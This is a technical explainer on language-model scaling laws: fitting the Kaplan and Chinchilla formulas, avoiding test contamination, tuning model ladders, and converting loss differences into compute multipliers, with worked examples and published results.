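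Labs look for matching text and delete it from the training data. Chai and Xiong removed any training passage that exactly matched a test passage. Magnusson and colleagues looked for matching paragraphs and removed the whole document around each match, but they skipped code because short lines recur so often there that matches mean little. Reflection AI breaks each validation sample into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and removes any training document that contains at least 30 per cent of them. A 112-token sample has 100 such runs, so the company removes a document that copies 42 consecutive tokens, which contain 30 runs, but keeps one that copies only 41. None of these methods reliably catches a paraphrase or a translation.

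Private code is appealing largely because unpublished text can't turn up in a web crawl. Private text is especially useful for testing other companies' models, because a lab can't remove the test text from their training data. Reflection AI removed matches with its validation sets from Beam's training data but could not do so for the open models it compared with Beam. Without the validation text, outsiders can't tell whether the open models trained on some of it, which would favour them, or whether it resembles Beam's training mixture, which would favour Beam.

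Paloma is public, so anyone can repeat a measurement on it, but its text is also more likely to leak into training data. Some of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplied part of Delphi's training data, so the two could overlap unless Marin removed the matches. Larger models generally memorize more, so leaked text would probably lower their losses the most and make the scaling curve look steeper than it is.

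## Fitting a scaling law and predicting the loss of a larger model

Once a lab has decided how to count compute and which loss to measure, it can forecast the loss of a model it has not yet trained. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Train a scaling ladder, using one recipe throughout.
2. Tune the training settings at each size, so that every model does about as well as its size allows.
3. Fit a curve to the final losses, leaving out the largest models.
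4. Compare the curve's predictions with the losses of the models left out.
5. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run.

Poor tuning or an unreliable fit can make the loss forecast inaccurate, and even a small error in predicted loss can become a large error when converted into compute.

### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found a simple power law for each resource:

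$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaFLOP-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Each of the first two laws applies when only its own resource is scarce, and the compute law applies when the lab picks the best model size for its compute budget. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, cutting it by about 5 per cent.

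These formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so the loss they predict keeps falling toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves had to flatten before reaching zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

The most influential result in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was that, as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. A lab with a thousand times more compute would therefore make its model 155 times larger and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built very large models and trained them on fairly little data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

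### Separate terms for model size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, concluded that such models were far too large for their data. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is again the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, since a finite model would fall short of a perfect predictor however long it trained. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a finite number of optimization steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each penalty shrinks as N and D grow.

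With this formula, a lab can work out how to divide a fixed compute budget. Because C ≈ 6ND, making the model 1 per cent larger means training it on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The size penalty then falls by α per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by β per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

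$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute, so with 1,000 times more compute, each should be about 32 times larger. If β is larger than α, the loss due to limited data falls faster as data is added, so model size should grow faster than data.

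For a lab that always uses the best split, loss depends on compute alone:

$$L^{*}(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

K is a constant that combines the others. With α and β both near 0.35, γ is about 0.18, half of either exponent, because each increase in compute is split between a larger model and more data.

### The corrected constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in several ways. The best model size grew as C^0.49 or C^0.50 when they compared training runs directly, and as C^0.46 when they fitted the full formula. They suspected that the relationship was slightly curved.

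The Chinchilla team's optimizer had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 usable data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit was much better, and it agreed with the direct comparisons. One of the original team's lead authors then explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. The same mistake explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

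The published paper introduced a further error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too large.

The last three rows of this table follow from the constants. The budget is the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train Gopher, and loss is in nats per token.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
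|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute under the original constants, passing 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but stays near 20 under the corrected ones. DeepMind had already used 20 tokens per parameter when it tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of benchmarks.

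In the corrected formula, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 nats and its data penalty is 0.13, so it had far too little text for its size. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is only 0.03 nats, but a model with the best split of compute between size and data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

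Another lab can't simply copy these constants. Kaplan and colleagues warned that such values depend on the tokenizer. For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models and found that all five constants often differed greatly between model families.

### Equal-compute experiments

A lab can also find the best split without fitting the full formula by training models of several sizes, each with the same compute. Researchers call this the IsoFLOP method. The table below uses the corrected constants to show what a lab would see at a budget of 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

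| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 133 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 2.50 |

The losses form a valley with its lowest point near 1.5 billion parameters. The lab fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and takes the bottom as its estimate of the best size. It repeats this at several budgets, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of best size and compute. The slope of the line is the exponent for model size. (Marin's Delphi model with 6.7 billion parameters had this same budget and would sit well up the right-hand side of the valley.)

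For a fixed compute budget, a model four times larger or smaller than the optimal size has a loss only 3 per cent above the minimum. But a model of the optimal size could reach that same loss with about half the compute.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have used the method, and identifies several ways it can go wrong. One is that the curve of loss against model size is not an exact parabola, so unless α and β are equal, the minimum of the fitted parabola is slightly off the true minimum. This error is usually small. With the original Hoffmann constants and models ranging from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, it shifts the estimate by about 4 per cent. The shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the slope is correct but the recommended sizes are all slightly wrong.

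Badly placed experiments do more harm. If most of the models at some budgets are on one side of the loss curve's minimum, or the curve is too flat to locate the minimum, the errors can change with compute and grow when the lab extrapolates to larger budgets. Czech and colleagues read the data for Meta's Llama 3 off a published chart and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the full formula. For the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabola method gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than the direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed once they removed the off-centre and flat curves, which suggests that the choice of experiments caused most of the discrepancy.

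### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had reached the wrong split of compute between model size and training data because it used the same learning rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more important cause, which is that Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its parameter counts. In their fit to DeepMind's models, embeddings double the total for a model with 10 million other parameters but add only 5 per cent for one with 1 billion. The count without embeddings therefore grows faster than the full count as the models on a ladder get larger, and a researcher who uses it will overestimate how fast model size should grow.

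To test whether this was enough to explain the disagreement, they used the corrected Hoffmann formula to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of model sizes. When they left embeddings out of the parameter and compute counts, they got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the formula's original constants. Kaplan's figure was 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. When they gave each model several token budgets with matching schedules, as Hoffmann's team had done, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the schedule explanation required it to fall.

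Those models were tiny, so the experiment doesn't rule out that learning-rate warm-up and tuning contribute at larger sizes. These are the other causes that Lourie and colleagues cite from Porian and colleagues (2024).

The two papers also gave very different exponents for loss against compute, but much of the difference comes from how they define the exponent. Kaplan's exponent of about 0.05 describes how fast the whole loss falls, while Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.18 describes only the part above the irreducible loss, which shrinks proportionally much faster. Comparing the two directly would make the same progress look several times slower in Kaplan's paper than in Hoffmann's.

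### Tuning every size

A scaling law describes the lowest loss a training recipe can reach at each model size, so each small model used to fit it has to come close to its own lowest loss. Lourie and colleagues tested how much searching this takes by varying how many random combinations of settings they tried at each size.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
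| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak predictions for larger models |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need the most searching. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a lab tries four combinations at random, its chance of finding at least one that good is 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. The small models will therefore tend to look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

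The search is practical because small models take so little compute to train. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so 256 tries at the smallest size use less than half a per cent of the compute for that single run. Lourie and colleagues also recommend a few widely spaced sizes over many similar ones.

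Labs can't search hundreds of combinations of settings for a large model, so they usually use a rule to carry the settings over from smaller models. In Marin's recipe for Delphi, part of the rule scales the learning rate with the number of training tokens raised to the power of -0.3. A run ten times as long gets half the learning rate, other things being equal. If such a rule stops working at some size, larger models will perform worse than they could have, and the forecast will be wrong even if the curve was right. This is one reason to hold out the largest models on the ladder, since they are most likely to show the problem.

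### Waiting for the learning rate to decay

Most recipes reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. While the rate is high, the parameters keep jumping around a good solution. Once it falls, they settle, and the loss drops noticeably. A loss measured before this drop overstates the run's final loss.

It is risky to save money by using losses from partway through one long run in place of the final losses of shorter runs. Suppose a lab plans a run of 130 billion tokens and measures the loss after 20 billion. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss will be higher than that of a model whose whole schedule lasted 20 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues got the best results when the learning rate schedule matched the length of the run.

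Lourie and colleagues found that letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss cut the mean squared error of forecasts for their largest models by 98 per cent. Because that measure squares each error, the typical error fell by a factor of about seven. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data cut the mean squared error by 50 per cent.

Comparisons between recipes have the same problem. If one recipe has started lowering its learning rate and another has not, some of its apparent advantage may disappear by the end of training. In Marin's schedule, the learning rate rises for the first 10 per cent of the run, then stays constant until the last 20 per cent, when it falls linearly to zero. Two runs on this schedule are comparable only at the same stage, and preferably at the end.

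Choshen and colleagues nevertheless found that including losses from partway through training substantially improved their forecasts, provided they dropped roughly the first tenth of each run. They used published model families, many with only a few sizes, so the benefit of the extra measurements probably outweighed the error from unfinished learning-rate decay. A lab that designs its own ladder of models can complete enough runs that it doesn't need these intermediate losses.

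### Many curves through the same points

More than one curve can fit even good measurements. Researchers usually fit the Hoffmann formula by minimizing a penalty, called the Huber loss, on the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The penalty grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so a single failed run has less influence. A program starts from many different guesses for the constants, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result.

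The program can stop at a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Czech and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the problem. For any given α and β, the formula is a weighted sum, so standard least squares finds the best E, A and B directly. The program then has to search only over α and β, and it can check a dense grid of their values.

A more serious difficulty is that very different constants can fit almost equally well. As long as the models are small, a high E with a steep curve above it can look much like a low E with a shallower curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard method to four real ladders, including Delphi's and the reconstructed Hoffmann data. For each ladder, they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard method's. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute on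 the ladder, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Some of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard method's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible, so the researchers were accepting some fits that a better search would have rejected. They measured this gap with an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the lowest error that any constants in a box could achieve, and discards the box if that error is higher than the lowest found so far. But better optimization does not always remove the ambiguity. On a synthetic ladder, two fits within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

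The choice of curve can decide which recipe looks better at scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. Placing them before each main operation worked better at every size they tested. The fitted curves predicted that the other position would work better at some sizes beyond any they had trained, but only when each curve could have its own irreducible loss instead of sharing one. They preferred placing the layers before each operation, partly because a fitted curve is most reliable near its data.

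### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute

Compute affects only the part of the loss above the irreducible floor, and in a large model that part is a small share of the total. For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give a loss of 1.974 nats, of which 1.817 is irreducible and 0.157 is reducible. An error of 1 per cent in the total loss is 0.020 nats, or 13 per cent of the reducible part.

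The flatness of the curve magnifies the error again. For small errors,

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma} \times \frac{L}{L-E} \times \frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

With γ at 0.178, the first factor is 5.6. The second is 12.6, so a percentage error in loss becomes a percentage error in compute about 70 times as large. This approximation is inaccurate for larger errors, and the table gives exact values from the same curve.

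| Error in the forecast loss | If the forecast is too high, it matches a run with compute divided by | If the forecast is too low, it matches a run with compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 per cent | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 per cent | 10 | 51 |

Choshen and colleagues found that forecasts of loss typically had an error of about 4 per cent at best. They consider this accuracy useful because recipe changes that researchers had thought worth adopting also changed the loss by at least 4 per cent. Forecasts with errors of up to 20 per cent could still help to distinguish between many options. But a lab needs far greater precision to tell whether a new recipe saves a fifth of the compute, because on Chinchilla's curve that saving corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 per cent in the loss.

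The magnification depends heavily on E, the constant that ladders estimate least well. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their E at 0.03 nats, about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining loss. The original E of 1.69, with its matching constants, would give a noticeably different conversion from loss to compute, though both fits describe the same experiments.

### Forecasts made before the result

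Many curves fit the same ladder of smaller models, so a researcher who knows the larger model's loss can easily find one that predicts it. Registering the forecast in advance prevents this. OpenAI disclosed little about the method behind its GPT-4 forecast, but Marin has made such forecasts in the open.

For Delphi, Marin trained groups of models at equal compute, fitted a scaling law to the smaller budgets, and held out runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest has 25.0 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter. The fit used models with up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the forecast reached roughly 300 times beyond them. The final loss was within 0.2 per cent of it. (Marin used the same ladder to forecast benchmark scores.)

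On the corrected Hoffmann curve, a 0.2 per cent error in loss at 10^23 FLOP equals about 11 per cent of the compute. This conversion is rough because Delphi has a different tokenizer and different data, but it suggests that the forecast is precise enough to detect a fairly modest improvement in a recipe. The error is also about a twentieth of the typical best case that Choshen and colleagues found. Delphi's ladder was designed for forecasting, with one recipe and a consistent rule for its settings, while many of the model families in their collection came from projects with other aims.

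Marin's forecast was accurate even though Mlodozeniec and Frei found a wide range of fits for the same ladder at the same 300-fold distance. These findings can both be true because a 14-fold range in compute corresponds to only about 4 to 6 per cent of the loss at this scale. Still, Marin's chosen curve was very close to correct within that range. A well-designed recipe and fitting method may have made that likely, or Marin may have been somewhat lucky. One forecast isn't enough to tell which.

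Marin has since repeated the test with a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. At 10^23 FLOP, the model would train on about a trillion tokens. The summary accompanying Liang's post reports that the run beat the forecast but does not give the final loss. Although a lower loss means a better model, the gap is still an error in the scaling law's prediction. A final loss 0.2 per cent below the forecast would match Delphi's accuracy, while one 4 per cent below would mean that the law had badly overestimated the loss.

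## Converting a lower loss into a compute multiplier

A baseline scaling law gives loss as a function of compute. To convert a lower loss into a compute multiplier, a lab solves this law for the compute that the baseline would need to reach the new recipe's loss.

### The formula

Reflection AI published the formula it used when developing Beam. For each validation set, the company fits a curve to the final losses of its baseline ladder:

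$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here c is the irreducible loss, or floor, a sets how far the curve sits above the floor, and the negative exponent b sets how quickly the loss falls. If a new recipe reaches a loss of L with compute C, its multiplier, which the company calls compute efficiency (CE), is

$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

Everything after 1/C is the baseline curve solved for compute.

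Suppose that a lab's baseline has a = 300, b = −0.15 and c = 0.55, which is the same as

$$L = 0.30\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.15} + 0.55$$

With 10^22 FLOP, this baseline reaches a loss of 0.700. A new recipe reaches 0.690 with the same compute.

1. Subtracting the floor from the new loss leaves 0.140.
2. Dividing by 300 gives about 0.000467.
3. Raising this to the power 1/b, or −6.67, gives 1.61 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute the baseline would need.
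4. Dividing by the 10^22 FLOP actually used gives a multiplier of 1.61.

A 1.5 per cent lower loss is therefore equivalent to 61 per cent more compute. On the same curve, Reflection AI's 5 per cent noise threshold corresponds to a difference of only 0.0011 bits per byte. The company chose this threshold because the random seed and data sampling alone can produce differences of that size.

Papers also convert multipliers into percentage savings in different ways. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40 per cent saving, because it divides the compute saved by the compute the new method used. The saving is 29 per cent of the baseline's compute.

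### The effect of the floor

The baseline's floor is hard to estimate, and an error in it can greatly change the multiplier. Suppose the lab knows that its baseline reaches a loss of 0.850 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.700 at 10^22, but doesn't know the floor. It can refit a and b so that the curve passes through both points for any floor it picks.

| Floor (c) | Exponent (b) | Multiplier for a loss of 0.690 | Multiplier for a loss of 0.650 |
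|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | −0.131 | 1.57 | 12 |
| 0.55 | −0.150 | 1.61 | 15 |
| 0.58 | −0.175 | 1.67 | 22 |

At 10^21 FLOP, the three curves are less than 0.004 bits per byte apart, so another baseline run between the two points might not show which floor is right. The choice of floor hardly matters for a loss of 0.690, because the baseline would need only slightly more compute than its largest run to reach it. The baseline would need more than 10^23 FLOP to reach 0.650, and at that scale the lab has no measurements and the curves have separated.

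The multiplier becomes implausibly large as the new loss approaches the floor. With a floor of 0.55, a loss of 0.56 would give a multiplier of about 70 million. A loss below 0.55 would have no multiplier, because under the formula no amount of compute could bring the baseline's loss that low.

A lab can avoid much of this uncertainty by making comparisons only within the range of its baseline runs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* calculates its measured multipliers by interpolating between the two nearest training runs, and uses fitted curves only for larger budgets. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) applied the method to data instead of compute, estimating how much specialized text a reference method would need to match a new one. The reference method would need up to 1.87 times as much to match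 fine-tuning with general web text mixed in. They also kept all their estimates within the range of the reference curve.

### Testing a change at every size

Reflection AI tested every change to its training recipe on the ladder, including changes to the data mixture and number formats. It found little useful signal at the bottom of the ladder, in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

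The company also tried to change one thing at a time. It compared classifiers for web text while repeating the better pages on the same schedule, then kept its chosen classifier and varied the schedule. The best schedule was about 10 per cent more compute-efficient than sampling the retained pages evenly.

The company periodically bundled its changes together. If a bundle passed validation against the scaling projection, the combined recipe became the new baseline, so later changes had to improve on a recipe that already contained the earlier ones. Teams working on later training stages could also test the models trained with each bundle.

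*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public version of this process. It provides baseline ladders for two openly available architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Anyone proposing a new architecture trains it on the same data and compares its curve with the baseline's. A second phase trains 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of longer documents, to check that the gain persists. Contributors must also record failed trials, and a successful architecture can become a new baseline.

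ArchSpace offers three levels of tuning. The least thorough reuses the baseline's settings and trains one model per budget, or five in all. The next tries four to six model sizes per budget, which takes 20 to 30 runs. The most thorough also searches over the learning rate and batch size. Wang and colleagues give the example of 16 combinations, which would take 320 to 480 runs.

Testing a modified model with settings tuned for the standard one can lead a lab to reject a good idea. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that doing this with a modified transformer raised its loss by 0.0078 at one small size. The modified transformer also no longer showed an advantage that grew with scale.

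### When a multiplier changes with scale

Whether a multiplier stays constant depends on the exponents of the two curves. If the new recipe follows a curve with constants a′ and b′ and the same floor, then

$$CE(C) = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,b'/b-1}$$

The multiplier is the same at every scale when the exponents are equal, because the power of C is then zero. It grows with compute when the new recipe's loss falls faster. For example, if the old recipe's exponent were −0.15 and the new one's were −0.16, the multiplier would grow by 17 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute.

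The model growth paper found both patterns. Its largest gain came from starting with a shallower network, copying the middle layers partway through training, and training the copies separately. The researchers also tested a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the earliest group. The model that grew during training used this operator too.

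| Change to a standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the boundary operator | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper, narrower network | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |

The researchers hypothesize that a network can't use all its layers early in training. Larger compute-optimal models have more layers, so they would waste more compute by running all of them from the start. That would explain why growing a network during training helps more at larger scales.

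On a second dataset, the multiplier for growth was 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, and the fitted curves predict 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 and 2.7 at 10^25, a rise of about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers tested the forecast by training a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and its loss was 0.03 below the curve. On the corrected Hoffmann curve, a gap of that size at this budget is equivalent to roughly 45 per cent more compute. The run is good evidence that growth still helps at that scale, but it doesn't determine the multiplier very precisely, and the projection to 10^25 FLOP is for about 8,000 times as much compute as the run used.

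*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) introduces NESTOR, a mixture-of-experts model that selects attention parameters for each token, just as it selects experts. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model uses the same attention parameters for every token. NESTOR's compute multiplier over the ordinary model was 1.17, 1.13, 1.29 and 1.22 at four sizes from 100 million to 1 billion active parameters, with no clear trend as size increased. At the second size, the losses of two training runs that differed only in their random seed could differ by 0.010 nats, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the compute, so some of this variation is probably noise.

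The fitted exponents for NESTOR and the ordinary model were the same to three digits, which would suggest a constant multiplier, but NESTOR's fitted floor was lower. Taken literally, this means NESTOR would eventually reach losses that the ordinary model could not match with any amount of compute. That conclusion is hard to trust because each curve fits three constants to only four data points. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the floor depends on the text and should be the same for every model, so they use one value throughout.

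Tuning can make a constant gain appear to shrink. Most labs have long used an optimizer called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that their advantage over AdamW, measured mainly by the training tokens needed to reach a given loss, fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Each step with the newer optimizers can take up to about 10 per cent more computation, so counting all the computation could remove most of a 1.1-times gain.

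*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a steady multiplier of about 1.4 for models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay according to rules derived for each optimizer. When they used incorrect rules, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew. They think that poor tuning of large models explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Tuning may not explain all of the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues measured their multiplier of 1.1 on models trained with eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues focused on compute-optimal training.

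### Choosing the baseline

A weak baseline can produce a large multiplier without any real advance. Many optimizer papers compared their methods with AdamW using settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and made training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Papers had reported a twofold speedup for several of the new optimizers, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW.

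Even with good tuning, the multiplier depends on the baseline. At the largest size they tested, Chu and colleagues put NESTOR's multiplier at 4.1 over a dense transformer but only 1.22 over a mixture-of-experts model. Some mixture-of-experts models that limited most attention layers to nearby tokens did about as well as NESTOR at some sizes. The multiplier also depends on how compute is counted. NESTOR uses slightly less compute than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model when the count includes attention's comparisons between tokens, but 4 to 8 per cent more when the count leaves them out. Leaving them out would reduce NESTOR's lowest multiplier from 1.13 to between 1.05 and 1.09.

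The baseline can also determine whether a multiplier appears to grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A lab that used LSTMs as its baseline would see its multiplier rise as it trained larger transformers, even if it never changed the recipe.

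### Why separate multipliers may not multiply

Multiplying the gains from separate changes works if each change reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by a fixed proportion, whether or not the others are present. In practice, changes often alter one another's effects.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They took a modern recipe and reversed four improvements one at a time, including how the model normalizes its internal values and how it represents word order. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined gain of 3.55×. When they reversed all four together and compared fitted scaling curves, the gain was 1.33×. For the whole change from LSTMs to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

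The shortfall for the four improvements depends heavily on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7. This may be the fairer figure to compare with the predicted 3.55, because the separate effects also came from individual runs. It is still below the prediction, but by much less than the figure from fitted curves.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping the engine alone would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, removing one component from a modern recipe can do extra damage because the remaining components rely on it.

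When two changes are versions of the same idea, their multipliers also shouldn't be multiplied together. Normally each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Attention Residuals lets later layers select which earlier outputs to draw on. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) extends this method so that each layer can make several such selections at once. Over standard connections, the original method had a multiplier of 1.35 and the extended one 1.58. Multiplying these would give 2.13, but that would count the original's gain twice, because the extended method already includes it. A lab that already uses Attention Residuals should expect a further multiplier of about 1.17 (1.58 / 1.35) from the extension.

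Whether two changes combine well can depend on the architecture. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to Muon and measured perplexity, where lower is better. On a standard transformer with 350 million parameters, one refinement lowered perplexity from 16.60 to 16.52, the other lowered it to 16.57, and the two together lowered it to 16.51. On the Gated DeltaNet architecture, one lowered it from 24.26 to 24.02 and the other to 24.12, but the two together lowered it only to 24.12. Adding the weaker refinement therefore cancelled about two-fifths of the stronger one's benefit.

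Changes can reinforce one another too. *IMU-1* (2026) reports four architectural changes that separately lowered the training loss by 0.05 to 0.63 per cent. These reductions add up to 1.42 per cent, but the four changes together lowered it by 1.64 per cent. The difference is only 0.006 nats, so it may be noise.

Successive multipliers do combine exactly if the lab measures each one against a baseline that includes all the earlier changes. Let C₀, C₁ and C₂ be the compute that the original recipe, the recipe with one change, and the recipe with both changes need to reach the same loss. Then

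$$\frac{C_0}{C_2} = \frac{C_0}{C_1} \times \frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

Reflection AI turns a successful bundle into the next baseline, which makes it possible to multiply the gains from successive bundles. The multipliers still have to refer to the same loss. If a lab multiplies an early gain measured on small models by a later one measured on large models, it assumes the early gain did not change with scale.

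### Two readings for an overtrained model

Labs often train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. "Effective compute" can then refer to two different quantities.

The recipe reading defines a run's effective compute as the compute it actually used times the recipe's multiplier, which the lab has measured on compute-optimal models. The equal-loss reading defines it as the compute that a compute-optimal baseline run would need to reach the same loss.

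A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If its recipe is the same as the baseline's, the multiplier is 1, so its effective compute under the recipe reading is also 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Its effective compute under the equal-loss reading is lower, because a larger model trained on less text could reach the same loss with less compute. The size of the difference depends on the constants in the Hoffmann formula.

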